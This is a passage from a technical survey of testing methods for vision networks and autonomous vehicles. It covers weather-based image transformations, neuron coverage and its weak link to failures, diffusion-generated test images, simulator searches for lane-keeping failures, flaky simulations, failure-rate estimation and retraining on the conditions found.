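- visual change = 0, if people cannot see the alteration or it improves the image
- visual change = 1 − VIF, otherwise

Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original image's visual information an altered image keeps, with 1 meaning perfect quality. A black or uniformly grey image keeps none of it, so its VIF should be 0 and its visual change should be 1.

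Hu and colleagues ran recognition experiments with about 2,000 people, who looked for cars in pictures altered in eight ways, including brightness, contrast, blur and frost. They used the answers to estimate how much visual change people tolerate before their performance suffers. For frost, the limit is 0.84 if the requirement concerns correct answers, and 0.91 if it is only that the answer stays the same as for the original picture, which a developer can check without labels. They tested 13 pre-trained image classifiers against their requirements and found weaknesses that existing methods had missed. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, failed on several pictures in which people easily recognise a car.

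A developer using Enki could compute the visual change of every altered image and exclude those beyond the human limit before scoring the context. A context that leaves too few usable images would not enter the archive. Repeating the comparison with random sampling and DeepTest under this rule would show how much of Enki's lead depends on images beyond that limit.

The method would need changes before it suited raindrops on a street camera. The participants had to recognise a car in a photograph, which is easier than finding every pedestrian in a busy scene. Visual change is also measured over the whole image, so a drop that hides one distant child counts as a very small change, and the image would pass even though no person could find the child. For detection, the check should therefore be applied to each labelled object separately.

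This limit suits tests of the detector itself. The wider project still needs illegible images, because a camera can go dark in operation, and a system that predicts the detector's failures should recognise that the detector cannot work on such a frame.

### Neuron coverage and the tools that maximise it

DeepTest's search for neuron activity comes from ordinary software testing. Testers measure what share of a program's statements they have run, because the rest could contain undiscovered faults. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes neuron coverage as the counterpart of this measure for neural networks.

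A neuron counts as active if its output exceeds a threshold. In a six-neuron example from Harel-Canada and colleagues, four neurons are active at a threshold of 0, so coverage is 67%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 leaves only one active and reduces coverage to 17% for the same network and input. Langford counts any output above zero as active.

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates. A test set of 10,000 handwritten digits activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, which seemed to leave much of each network untested. DeepXplore alters an image to raise coverage and so that several networks trained for the same task disagree about it. When they disagree, at least one must be wrong, so nobody has to label the new image. The method cannot detect a mistake that all the networks make.

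DeepTest applies the idea to networks that steer a car. It alters road images, for example by shifting them or adding fog, and favours alterations that activate neurons that earlier images did not. It judges an output wrong if it breaks an expected relation between outputs. For example, the car should steer about the same way in fog as in clear air on the same stretch of road. Later tools refined the coverage measure by dividing each neuron's range of outputs into sections or by looking for unusually high outputs.

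All these tools are based on the assumption that inputs activating more of the network are more likely to reveal its faults. In an ordinary program, a test can reveal a faulty statement only by executing it, so tests need to cover every statement. A neural network's errors depend on the combined strength of many signals rather than on a single faulty statement, and the network can produce a wrong output for an image using neurons that the test set has already activated many times.

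### Why coverage is a poor guide to failure

Langford measured coverage and accuracy for each of his contexts. When he varied brightness or contrast, the two rose and fell together, with a correlation above 0.5. Dark or flat images send weaker signals into the network, so fewer neurons become active and the network makes more mistakes. A tool that maximises coverage therefore tends to pick bright, clear images, although a tester wants images that cause mistakes. Near-black images, which have both low coverage and low accuracy, may make this correlation stronger than it would be in a realistic range.

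Raindrops hardly changed coverage, probably because each one affects a small part of the image. Langford found no strong correlation between coverage and accuracy for raindrops, and the differences in coverage are too small to give a search for coverage much guidance. Enki can still use coverage as one of several measures because it looks for different values, including low ones, and when coverage barely varies, the F-scores can still distinguish one raindrop from another.

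Harel-Canada and colleagues tested on a larger scale the assumption that test sets with higher coverage produce more errors. They took two methods for making adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, deliberately computed change that makes a network err, and added a term that raises coverage by rewarding more varied neuron activity. They then generated 2,095 test sets with more than 200,000 images for eight networks. The correlation between coverage and errors was strong and positive in only 2 of 64 results, and it was negative in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, as coverage and naturalness were negatively correlated in 44 of 64 results.

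Other studies reached similar conclusions. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reported a correlation of −0.54 between a more elaborate coverage measure and the share of adversarial inputs, in an experiment with 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the number of faults that subsets of test images revealed, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found a weak link between higher neuron coverage and slightly lower robustness.

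*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers another explanation for the early results in favour of coverage. It argues that the tools found faults because they were searching for adversarial examples, which are common almost everywhere in the space that coverage measures divide up. The search also produced high coverage, which was mistaken for the reason the tools found faults.

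Much of the evidence against coverage has a related weakness. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, point out that studies of coverage have concentrated on adversarial examples and paid little attention to ordinary inputs that a network gets wrong. An adversarial example made by computing changes to a few pixel values is very different from an image taken through a wet lens. Langford's correlations are therefore more relevant to weather and lighting than the larger studies, although his data come from two networks and his own simulations.

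Kim and colleagues also examined a newer measure, NLC, which avoids thresholds by using the variance of each neuron's output and the covariance between neurons. Two test images with outputs of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding images with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so a larger test set can appear to cover less. NLC avoids this by ignoring any image that doesn't raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the images. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, it varied by up to 10.42% with the order, and the network's last layer supplied more than 89% of the total. They recommend judging a coverage measure by whether it responds to faults deliberately inserted into a network, or by whether it helps a test generator find useful failures.

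### Weather from generative image models

Enki, DeepTest and DeepXplore all depend on hand-written transformations. These give the developer direct control. For example, doubling the radius in g doubles the radius of the drop. But they also require someone to understand the condition well enough to program it. Blur and brightness are easy to program, while convincing snow, with covered lane markings and tyre tracks, is much harder.

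A generative model learns the appearance of a condition from pictures. DeepRoad, which Langford discusses as an alternative to his own approach, uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images, another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and both improve by training against each other. After training on real pictures of snow, DeepRoad can turn a clear road into a snowy one without a formula for snow. However, it needs enough snowy pictures, and the result depends on which features the model learned from them. The developer can also no longer adjust the snow precisely, for example by increasing its cover by 10% while keeping everything else the same.

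Diffusion models have since largely taken over this work. They learn to remove noise that has been gradually added to training images. To make a new image, they start from random noise and remove a little at a time, often following a written description. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) compared three ways of using them to change road images from a driving simulator. The first edits the whole image according to an instruction, the second fills in selected parts, and the third also refines the filled-in image using the outlines of the original. The experiments covered 52 driving conditions in six categories, far more than anyone is likely to program by hand.

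The method that used outlines relies on ControlNet, an additional network that steers a diffusion model with a drawing, a set of edges or some other signal. Training ControlNet requires images paired with such signals. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes it poorly suited to testing, because the steering works only for the kinds of change in the training examples, and testers are looking for failures that nobody has collected yet.

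Their own method, HyNeA, keeps the additional network but trains it afresh for every test case:

1. The diffusion model generates an image from random noise.
2. The network under test processes the image.
3. A loss function measures how far its output is from a chosen wrong answer.
4. HyNeA works backwards through the whole generation process to find out how to change the additional network so that the loss falls, and generates the image again.

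The cycle continues until the network under test makes the intended mistake. The diffusion model stays fixed, which should keep the images realistic. For object detectors, the loss uses only the five most confident detections, because any one detection would have little influence on a sum over thousands. Weissl and colleagues report 20% to 100% more relevant failures than earlier generative methods at a similar running time.

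HyNeA searches towards a goal, so it could converge on one kind of failure, a problem that novelty search avoids, although starting each case from different noise gives it some variety. It also produces individual images rather than contexts that apply to a whole sample. A developer can see that the detector missed the cyclist in one generated street, but still has to work out whether the light, the road surface or the cyclist's coat was the cause. With a hand-written T, by contrast, only the condition changes between x and x′.

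### Checking generated images

An altered test image is useful only if its label is still right. When HyNeA changes an image until a classifier no longer labels it "car", the car may have turned into something else, so the classifier is correct and the test's label is wrong. An image can also keep its correct label but look unlike anything a camera would record, so realism and label correctness need separate checks.

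Human judgment is the most direct check on both. In the evaluation by Weissl and colleagues, human raters judged HyNeA's images to be up to 90% more realistic than those from earlier methods, and automatic quality measures showed 40% to 100% less visual degradation. These figures only compare test generators with one another. They don't show what share of the images would pass as photographs, which a tester needs to know to judge how many of the reported failures are real.

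Without checks, image generation can produce pictures that people cannot recognise. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) reports that participants in perception experiments often could not recognise images from earlier generation methods, so their answers were nearly random. Adding a diffusion model trained on handwritten digits made the generated digits look more natural. Even a realistic picture can lack a single correct label, though, since the work aimed to create digits on which people disagree and succeeded partly because the images looked natural.

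For driving, the correct action can replace the label. *Efficient Domain Augmentation* removed every condition that would change what the car ought to do, which left 52. The remaining tests are easy to judge because the car should drive as it did in the original image. But this filter also removes conditions that a good driver would respond to. If thick fog requires a lower speed, the filtered test set cannot show whether the car slows down.

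Automatic checks can process far more images than people can. The same work used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, to sort the 52 conditions into three groups by their distance from the training data. An autoencoder rebuilds familiar images better than unfamiliar ones, so its error gives a rough measure of that distance. The work generated 2,000 images for each condition.

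A large distance may mean that image generation failed, or that the image realistically shows a condition missing from the training data, which is what the tester hoped to find. Rejecting all distant images would remove both kinds, so distance is more useful for deciding which images people should look at first than which to delete.

Scores that statistically compare generated images with real photographs do not suit every kind of image. Harel-Canada and colleagues used two common scores to judge naturalness but left out their handwritten digits, because both scores are tuned to natural pictures with a foreground and a background. A score that works for streets in daylight may likewise need checking before anyone uses it on images taken through a wet windscreen.

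### Conditions that nobody has modelled

Like any search that relies on T, Enki can explore only conditions that a developer has chosen to simulate. It can still find combinations of them that nobody considered, such as a moderate drop that becomes dangerous only at dusk.

Hazard checklists can help a developer think of more conditions to simulate. Hu and colleagues chose their image transformations using a list of 1,470 ways in which light, air, objects or the camera can interfere with computer vision. They judged 954 of these hazards relevant to changes in a single image. Of 50 transformations in two common software collections, 45 could produce one of these hazards. Such a list may remind a developer to simulate lens frost or glare, but it includes only hazards its compilers thought of.

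Generative models reduce the programming, since a written request for snow can replace a simulation of it. With an instruction-based tool, someone still has to name the condition. HyNeA doesn't require this and may find a failure that nobody had in mind, but it can only produce images that its diffusion model can generate. If the model's training images lack a certain kind of dirt on a camera lens, HyNeA is unlikely to generate it, and the dirt's effect will probably first appear in images from a car on the road.

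## Stress-testing whole vehicles and robots in simulation

Enki, HyNeA and similar tools evaluate a network's output for each image. A car acts on a continuous stream of images, so an error on one may not affect where it goes, but a long series of small errors can take it off the road. To find out which errors matter, testers run the complete vehicle in a simulator and check, for example, whether it leaves its lane.

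### When an error becomes a failure

Suppose a neural network steers a car using camera images. At 15 mph the car covers 6.7 metres a second, or about 34 cm between images if the camera takes 20 a second. If the network turns the car 2° away from the correct heading for one image and then corrects itself, the car ends up about 1 cm to the side. If the heading stays 2° off, the car drifts 23 cm a second, and starting from the middle of a four-metre lane, its centre crosses the edge after about 8.5 seconds. A test that scores each image separately would record the same 2° error in both cases.

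The drift can also get worse, because the car's steering determines what its camera sees next. As the car moves sideways, the lane markings appear at angles that may be rare in the training images, so the network's errors may grow. Recorded images can't reproduce this feedback, since they show the road from the original car's position. In a closed-loop test, the network steers based on a simulated image, and the simulator then moves the car and draws the next image from its new position.

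In *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, Riccio and Tonella (2020) make the same point about tools that alter single camera images. These tools test the steering network in isolation, so they cannot show whether a wrong steering angle takes the car out of its lane. Riccio and Tonella could therefore compare their own tool with DLFuzz, which alters pixels, on handwritten digits but not on driving.

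### How a scenario is encoded, simulated and scored

A scenario's genome holds the values a simulator needs to build the scene, such as the shape of the road, the routes and speeds of other road users, and the weather. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out that many of these values depend on one another. If an algorithm chooses them separately, it may place a lorry on the wrong side of the road or send a cyclist through a wall, so a generator needs rules for rejecting impossible scenes.

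Riccio and Tonella vary only the road. Their program draws a smooth curve through ten control points, each 25 metres from the one before, and mutates the road by moving one of the points. It rejects a road that crosses itself, goes outside a square of fixed size, or starts and ends at the same point. The BeamNG driving simulator then builds a two-lane asphalt road through green grass on a clear day, and the car has to stay in the right-hand lane.

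Other encodings make different roads easy to reach. *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding* (Blattner, Birchler and Kehrer, 2024) uses a Frenet encoding, which describes a road by how sharply it bends at each point along its length. Tightening one bend rotates the rest of the road, whereas moving a control point changes the road only nearby.

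After each run, the program turns the recorded drive into a score. For lane keeping, Riccio and Tonella use the smallest margin during the drive:

margin = minimum of (w/2 − d)

Here w is the width of the lane and d is the distance of the car's centre from the middle of the lane. In a four-metre lane, a car that strays by at most 1.5 metres scores 0.5, and one that strays by 2.3 metres scores −0.3 and fails. The score guides the search better than a plain pass or fail because it also ranks successful drives by how close they came to failure. It is lenient, though, since a car 1.8 metres wide still scores 0.9 when its centre is 1.1 metres from the middle and its wheels begin to cross the line.

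A common measure is time to collision, the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 30 metres behind a lorry and approaching it at 10 metres a second has a time to collision of three seconds. The lowest value during the run can serve as the score.

Classifying a digit takes milliseconds, while a driving simulation can take several minutes, so a search over roads must use far fewer evaluations than a search over images. This makes the choice of what to search for more important.

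### Searching for the worst case

The most direct approach is to use the margin or the time to collision as the fitness score and minimize it. AsFault, a tool by Gambi, Müller and Fraser, searches for roads that defeat a lane-keeping system. Riccio and Tonella's lane score is similar to AsFault's.

A single score can favour the wrong scenario. Consider three simulated encounters with a pedestrian:

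| Scenario | Smallest gap | Speed of the car at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 m (contact) | 1 m/s |
| B | 0.5 m | 14 m/s |
| C | 3 m | 10 m/s |

A search for the smallest gap would rank A, a bump at walking pace, above B, a near miss at 50 km/h. A multi-objective search for both small gaps and high speeds keeps A and B but drops C, because B is both closer and faster than C. Many-objective search extends this to more scores, for example one for each safety requirement, so that the search does not concentrate on requirements that are easy to break. Abdessalem and colleagues have used it to look for failures that arise when several functions of a car interact.

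The same group's NSGAII-DT combines multi-objective search with decision trees, which group scenarios by asking yes-or-no questions about their settings. Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) explain in *DeepHyperion* that the trees identify the combinations of settings most likely to cause trouble, and the search then concentrates there. The search targets collisions and fast near-collisions with pedestrians. It therefore uses simulation time on dangerous scenes but leaves other parts of the scenario space almost untested.

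A worst-case search also tends to find crashes that no driver could prevent. At 14 metres a second, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs more than 12 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. If a pedestrian steps out five metres ahead, the crash scores very well in the search, but the developer learns little about the software. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) therefore requires tests to show that the failure was avoidable in real conditions. Checking whether an ideal driver could have braked in time removes many useless cases. But the check has to start early enough in the scene, because a careful driver might already have slowed down beside a row of parked vans.

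### Searching for the boundary between passing and failing

Under ISO/PAS 21448, a safety standard for assisted and automated driving, developers have to identify unsafe situations and either show that they are sufficiently implausible or take countermeasures. Finding one extreme road on which the car fails is of limited use, because it doesn't show how much milder the road would have to be for the car not to fail.

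Riccio and Tonella built DeepJanus to find that boundary. Each candidate is a pair of similar roads, and the tool looks for pairs in which the car stays in its lane on one road and leaves it on the other. It starts with a road that the car can handle, copies it and moves a control point in one copy. After simulating both, it multiplies the two margins, and if the product is not positive it sets the score to −1. Lower scores are better:

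| Margin on road 1 | Margin on road 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | −1 |

Two comfortable drives and two clear failures both score badly, so the search approaches the boundary from either side. A second score keeps the pairs varied:

distance to the nearest pair in the archive − k × distance between the two roads in the pair

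For roads, k is 0.01, so this score rewards variety much more than closeness within a pair. The archive makes up for this, because when a new boundary pair is very similar to a stored one, DeepJanus keeps the pair whose two roads are more alike. It also replaces some of the weakest candidates with new ones in each generation, in case the search gets stuck.

Riccio and Tonella tested two versions of a lane-keeping network with the same design. They trained the weaker one on a single road shaped like a sine wave and the stronger one on a set that also included 30 varied roads. To decide whether a boundary road was realistic, they used an American highway guideline, which recommends a curve radius of at least 47 feet (14.3 metres) at 15 mph. The table counts the roads on the failing side of the boundary:

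| Network | Roads within the guideline | Roads with tighter curves |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 1 | 141 |
| Weaker | 56 | 173 |

About a quarter of the weaker car's boundary failures were on roads that an engineer might build. The stronger car had one such failure, on a road that met the guideline by less than five inches. Human raters also found the weaker car's boundary roads easier to drive, choosing them in 79 of the 88 comparisons on which both raters agreed.

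The average distance of the boundary from a perfectly straight road separates the networks less clearly. On the passing side, it was 56.0 for the stronger network and 52.9 for the weaker one, a statistically significant difference. On the failing side, it was 57.2 and 55.6, a difference that is not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.09). The number of realistic failures is therefore more useful to a developer than the distance.

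The stronger network's result is encouraging only within narrow limits. A highway guideline doesn't cover car park ramps or many old mountain roads, where a real car also has to stay in lane. The experiment also leaves out rain, darkness and traffic. The training and test roads both came from automatic generators, so they may resemble each other more than they resemble real roads.

### Mapping failures across the features of a scenario

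DeepHyperion applies MAP-Elites, the grid-based search described earlier, to learned systems. Zohdinasab and colleagues used it on a lane-keeping car in the same simulator to map the kinds of road on which the car fails or comes closest to failing.

The researchers began with the axes of the map, because developers have to understand them. They rated 440 random roads for smoothness, complexity and the range of directions covered, then looked for computable measures that agreed with the ratings. The tightest curve radius, the number of turns and the number of compass sectors agreed best, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.66. The researchers also added two measures of the drive itself, the average distance from the middle of the lane and the variation in steering angle.

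Each run began with 40 random roads, from which the tool chose 24 that were as different as possible. The MAP-Elites search then mutated roads from the map, simulated the new roads, and kept the road with the lowest margin in each cell. Because every filled cell has the same chance of selection, the search does not concentrate on the worst road found so far.

Zohdinasab and colleagues gave DeepHyperion and DeepJanus ten hours per run and repeated each experiment ten times. They measured distinct failures by counting the cells with at least one failing road, on a grid of up to 25 by 25 cells. With the two driving measures as axes, DeepHyperion filled about 112 cells on average, and 53 of them contained a failure. DeepJanus reached about five. DeepHyperion found between 140 and 213 failing roads per run, depending on the axes, compared with 5.2 for DeepJanus.

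This comparison favours DeepHyperion, because DeepJanus stops at the boundary and keeps only pairs that differ sufficiently from one another. Ten hours may also have been too short for DeepJanus. In Riccio and Tonella's experiment, it produced 12 candidates in each of 100 generations, or about 1,200 new roads. Simulating that many in ten hours would leave only 30 seconds for each.

The number of distinct failures depends heavily on the map's axes. Steering variation and lane position gave the most failing cells, from 183 failing roads, but lane position and the number of turns gave more failing roads, 213. With the least productive pair of axes, the failures fell into only 10.5 cells on average, or at least 13 failing roads per cell. A finer grid would raise the count without revealing any new problems. DeepJanus has a similar setting, the minimum distance between archived pairs, and lowering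 it makes the archive larger. A count of distinct failures is therefore only useful for comparing tools on the same map with the same cell size.

The choice of axes also affects what a developer can learn from a map. The clearest failure regions appeared on maps that included the car's average distance from the middle of the lane. This is partly circular, because a car that drives close to the edge is already close to meeting the definition of failure. A map based only on the number of turns and the tightest curve would be easier to act on, but it had no region where failure was highly likely. The most practical finding was that roads with at least one very sharp turn were likely to cause failures when the car also drove near the edge of its lane.

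DeepHyperion checks that a road doesn't cross itself, but it doesn't apply the highway guideline. In the DeepJanus experiment, almost all of the stronger network's boundary failures were on roads with curves tighter than the guideline allows, so applying the guideline to DeepHyperion's roads might remove many of its failures.

### Traffic that reacts to the car

Tests on an empty road leave out other drivers. The simplest way to add them is to give each vehicle a fixed path and speed, but such a vehicle will drive into the tested car if it is in the way. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that tests with such vehicles miss failures that arise when several vehicles react to one another.

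*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* presents EVITA, a tool that evolves scenarios in which several autonomous vehicles are tested at once, on highways and on city streets with traffic lights. Autonomous vehicles are becoming more likely to encounter each other on real roads, and the paper reports that more than 1,400 are being tested in the United States.

Tests can also simulate drivers instead of giving vehicles fixed paths. *A Driver-Vehicle Model for ADS Scenario-Based Testing* models drivers with behaviour trees, which are hierarchies of rules that choose a manoeuvre for the current situation. In a test of a real driving system, these simulated drivers led to crashes that would have been impractical to script as fixed paths.

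Game-based testing gives each road user its own interests. *SavviDriver* (Chan, Zilberman and Cheng, 2026) applies it to autonomous vehicles in varied traffic with several interacting road users. It follows the same group's *SafeDriveRL*, which combines non-cooperative game theory, where each player acts for its own benefit, with reinforcement learning, a method of learning by trial and reward. *SafeDriveRL* aimed to explore unexpected human behaviour, which is harder to define in advance than rain or darkness.

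A game model can show how human drivers respond to an autonomous car's behaviour, which a test with fixed paths cannot. Suppose a driver in a merging lane gains 2 points by getting in front of the car, loses 100 in a crash and gets 0 by waiting. If the car gives way with probability p, the expected score for cutting in is 2p − 100(1 − p), which is positive when p is above about 98%. A very cautious car therefore encourages drivers to cut in. However, many game models assume that every player calculates the best response perfectly, while people in traffic have to decide quickly and often misjudge.

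An opponent rewarded only for causing crashes can also produce scenarios in which the car cannot avoid one. *Generating Test Cases for Autonomous Vehicles With Controllable Levels of Difficulty* (Wang, Ma and Lai, 2026) addresses this with a game-based method that lets the tester set how hard the scenario is.

### Evolutionary search against random generation

The DeepJanus and DeepHyperion experiments do not show that evolutionary search is better than random generation, because neither compares the search with a random generator. Suppose ten hours are enough for 300 simulations. DeepHyperion's 140 or more failures would be a clear improvement if one random road in ten causes a failure, since random generation would then find 30 in that time, but the advantage would largely disappear if half of all random roads do, since it would then find 150. The 40 random roads at the start of each DeepHyperion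 run could provide a rough estimate of the failure rate of random roads. Enki did beat random sampling, but on single images and partly with pictures too dark to use.

Tool competitions suit the comparison better, because the organisers can give every tool the same car, simulator and time. The Workshop on Search-Based and Fuzz Testing (SBFT), previously called SBST, has run several for cyber-physical systems (machines controlled by software), including a track in 2023 and a competition to generate tests for drones in 2024. Some entries are not evolutionary, such as WOGAN, a 2023 entrant that generates tests with a generative adversarial network. But ranking complete tools doesn't isolate the effect of evolution, because they also differ in how they encode roads and which roads they reject. A direct test would replace the selection step of one evolutionary tool with random choice and leave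 everything else the same.

A newer competition had a different task, test selection for self-driving cars. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) compared five tools with a baseline. The tools choose which existing tests to rerun after a software change. Good selection saves simulation time, but the results don't show which method is best at finding new failures.

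### Simulators that give different results

A test is flaky if running it twice on the same program can give different results. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives the example of a test that passes nine times out of ten and then fails for no obvious reason. In principle, a simulator with fixed random numbers should repeat a drive exactly. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) explains that it may not because of the physics calculations, the image rendering, and the timing of processes that run at the same time.

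*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports that vehicles in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, took significantly different paths when tests were repeated from the same starting conditions. Collisions and a heavily loaded computer were two of the main causes. Both are common in a search for failures, because the search provokes collisions and often keeps the computer busy for hours.

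Estimates of how many tests are flaky vary widely. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports only 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of a failed test. These are shares of all tests. The share may be higher among the failures a search reports, because a search selects for bad results, including those due to chance. Suppose 300 roads each have a 5% chance of causing a failure in any one run. A search that simulates each road once will report about 15 failures, and if those 15 roads are simulated again, probably at most one will fail.

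Boundary tests are especially sensitive to variation between runs. If the car passes one road of a DeepJanus pair by 5 cm and fails the other by 5 cm, a variation of 10 cm can reverse either result. Repeating each test helps but is slow. At two minutes a run, repeating 183 failures five times takes about 30 hours, three times as long as the search that found them. Even ten repeats have a 35% chance of missing a failure that occurs in one run out of ten.

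A failure may be real even if it does not recur. A network that keeps the car in its lane on only nine of ten runs through the same bend is unsafe, and the failed run reveals this. If the variation comes from an overloaded computer, however, the failure reflects the test equipment more than the car. Developers therefore need to record the computer's load and the vehicles' paths along with the result.

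### The reality gap

A simulator can give the same result every time and still be inaccurate. Its images may lack the glare of a low sun, its tyres may grip too well, and its drivers may be more courteous than real ones. Developers will then waste time on some failures that would never happen on a road. Real failures that never appear in the simulator are more dangerous, because nobody knows to look for them.

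Running the same test in a second simulator is a partial check that takes little effort. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes digital siblings, a method that runs independent searches in two simulators and produces a map of failures from each. It then transfers tests between the simulators and merges the maps, giving priority to tests with the same result in both. During the search, however, each test runs in only one simulator, so the search can spend hours evolving scenarios that exploit a quirk of that simulator. Running every candidate in both simulators from the start would avoid this but take about twice as much computation.

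A failure is more credible when two simulators both produce it, but both may include the same simplification, such as a perfectly clean lens. When they disagree, one may model a real effect that the other leaves out, so a developer who discards every such test may lose the more realistic result.

Only a physical test can show whether a simulated failure also happens in the real world. There is much less evidence on this than on repeat runs. *SensoDat* (2024) notes that drones have behaved differently in real and simulated versions of the same test, and differently between simulated runs, but it doesn't report how often failures recur. To measure that, a team would need to repeat a sample of simulated failures on a test track, along with a sample of simulated passes to find failures that the simulator missed.

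### Why failures found are not a failure rate

The failure rate in use depends on how often each scenario occurs on the road as well as on what the car does in it:

failure rate = sum over all scenarios of (share of real driving × probability of failure)

As with the archive of raindrops, the share of failed tests in a search does not estimate this rate, because the search does not choose scenarios by how common they are.

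The same applies to the probabilities on DeepHyperion's maps. For each cell, Zohdinasab and colleagues divided the number of failing roads by the number of roads the search had generated there. They highlighted cells where this share was above 80% and the lower end of its confidence interval was above 65%. The interval accounts for the small number of roads in a cell, but not for how the search chose them. Many are mutations of roads that had already caused trouble, so a random real road with the same number of turns and the same tightest curve may be much easier to drive.

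Importance sampling can correct a failure rate when tests over-represent dangerous scenarios by a known amount. Suppose that heavy rain with a car cutting in makes up 0.1% of real driving but half of 1,000 tests, and that 50 of those 500 tests fail. These failures are 5% of all tests, but weighting them by how often the situation really occurs gives 10% × 0.1%, or one failure in 10,000 drives. The tester must know how much more often each scenario appears in the tests than on the road. An ordinary evolutionary search does not provide this ratio, because each new candidate depends on the results of earlier ones.

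If none of the other 500 tests fails, the upper limit on their failure rate is about 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6%, with 95% confidence, by a standard statistical rule. That is 60 times the contribution from the dangerous scenes. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 ordinary drives without a failure. A search that concentrates on dangerous scenes can leave most of this uncertainty in place.

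Dangerous situations are rare in ordinary driving, a problem that Mcity, a test centre at the University of Michigan, calls the "curse of rarity". Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports that simulated traffic trained to perform dangerous manoeuvres can reduce the test miles required by 99.99%. Testers can use these shorter tests to estimate a crash rate only if they correct for how much more often the simulated drivers behave dangerously than real ones.

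*Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* combines the two tasks in one framework but keeps them as separate steps. An efficient search looks for failures, and a risk assessment then uses a model of the sensor noise distribution to estimate how serious they are overall. For the lane-keeping car, the second step would need data on how often real roads contain each kind of bend. A developer can start repairing the car without those data, because a failure on a plausible road is worth fixing even if nobody knows how common that kind of road is.

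## Making the system sturdier with the conditions the search finds

Once a search has found raindrops or bends that cause trouble, a developer can use them to improve the system before release, usually by retraining it with the difficult conditions included if it is a neural network, or by choosing better settings if it is an ordinary controller. The aim is robustness in Langford's sense, meaning that the system should cope with the condition without having to adapt on the road.

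### Retraining on Enki's contexts

Langford trains a new network using the 50 contexts in Enki's archive, which Enki kept because each made the original network behave differently. The new network has the same structure as the original but starts from fresh values. In each epoch, or pass through the training images, the program alters about half of the images. For each of these, it picks a context at random from the archive and applies it with the transformation T. The labels stay the same because the altered images still show the same objects, such as a pedestrian behind a drop.

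The original KITTI detector trained for 25 epochs. If retraining takes as long, the network trains on each street image about 12 times clean and 12 times altered. That makes roughly 80,000 altered images from only 50 contexts, so each context's raindrop appears in the same place in about 1,600 of them. The network may learn to handle those 50 drops and little else. Langford suggests reducing this risk by fuzzing, which changes a context slightly each time the program uses it. He left it out of his experiment to compare the exact contexts that each method chose.

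### Measuring how much the output changes

To measure improvement, Langford compares a network's output for a clean image with its output for the altered versions. A classifier's output is a list of probabilities, one for each category. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one such list is from another. It is zero if they are identical, and it grows as the altered image takes probability away from the categories that the network favoured for the clean one. With clean probabilities p and altered probabilities q, it is

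D(p, q) = p₁ ln(p₁ ÷ q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂ ÷ q₂) + … + pₙ ln(pₙ ÷ qₙ)

The robustness of the network on one image is then

robustness = 1 ÷ (largest D over all contexts)

Langford averages this over the test images. The formula comes from *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness* (2019), which uses the inverse so that a larger disturbance gives a lower score. That paper searches for the worst alteration by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing the image in the direction that increases the divergence. Langford takes the worst case from a fixed list of contexts, so a list without difficult contexts makes a network look more robust than it is.

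Here are two invented networks looking at a picture of a car:

| Network | Image | Car | Deer | Other | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clean | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | |
| A | Small drop | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| A | Large drop | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| B | Clean | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | |
| B | Large drop | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The large drop gives network A a robustness of 1.2. With only the small drop in the list, the score would have been 27. Network B scores 11 with the large drop, about nine times as much as A, yet both networks misclassify the car as a deer. B's output changes less because B had lower confidence in the car label without the drop. The measure doesn't use the correct label, so developers need to read it together with accuracy or recall.

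Averaging robustness across images also lets a few images that the condition barely disturbs account for most of an improvement. If nine images have a robustness of 1 and a tenth has a divergence of only 0.01, and so a robustness of 100, the average is 10.9. If Enki's brightness archive contains near-black images, as its accuracy results suggest, the largest divergence will often come from an image with no information left in it.

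### How much of the gain comes from Enki

Langford compared networks retrained on Enki's contexts with the original networks and with networks retrained in the same way on random contexts. Retraining on random contexts shows how much varied training images help without a search to choose them. The last column of this table is the difference between the two published figures and estimates the gain from random retraining alone.

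| Data | Condition | Enki over original | Enki over random | Random over original |
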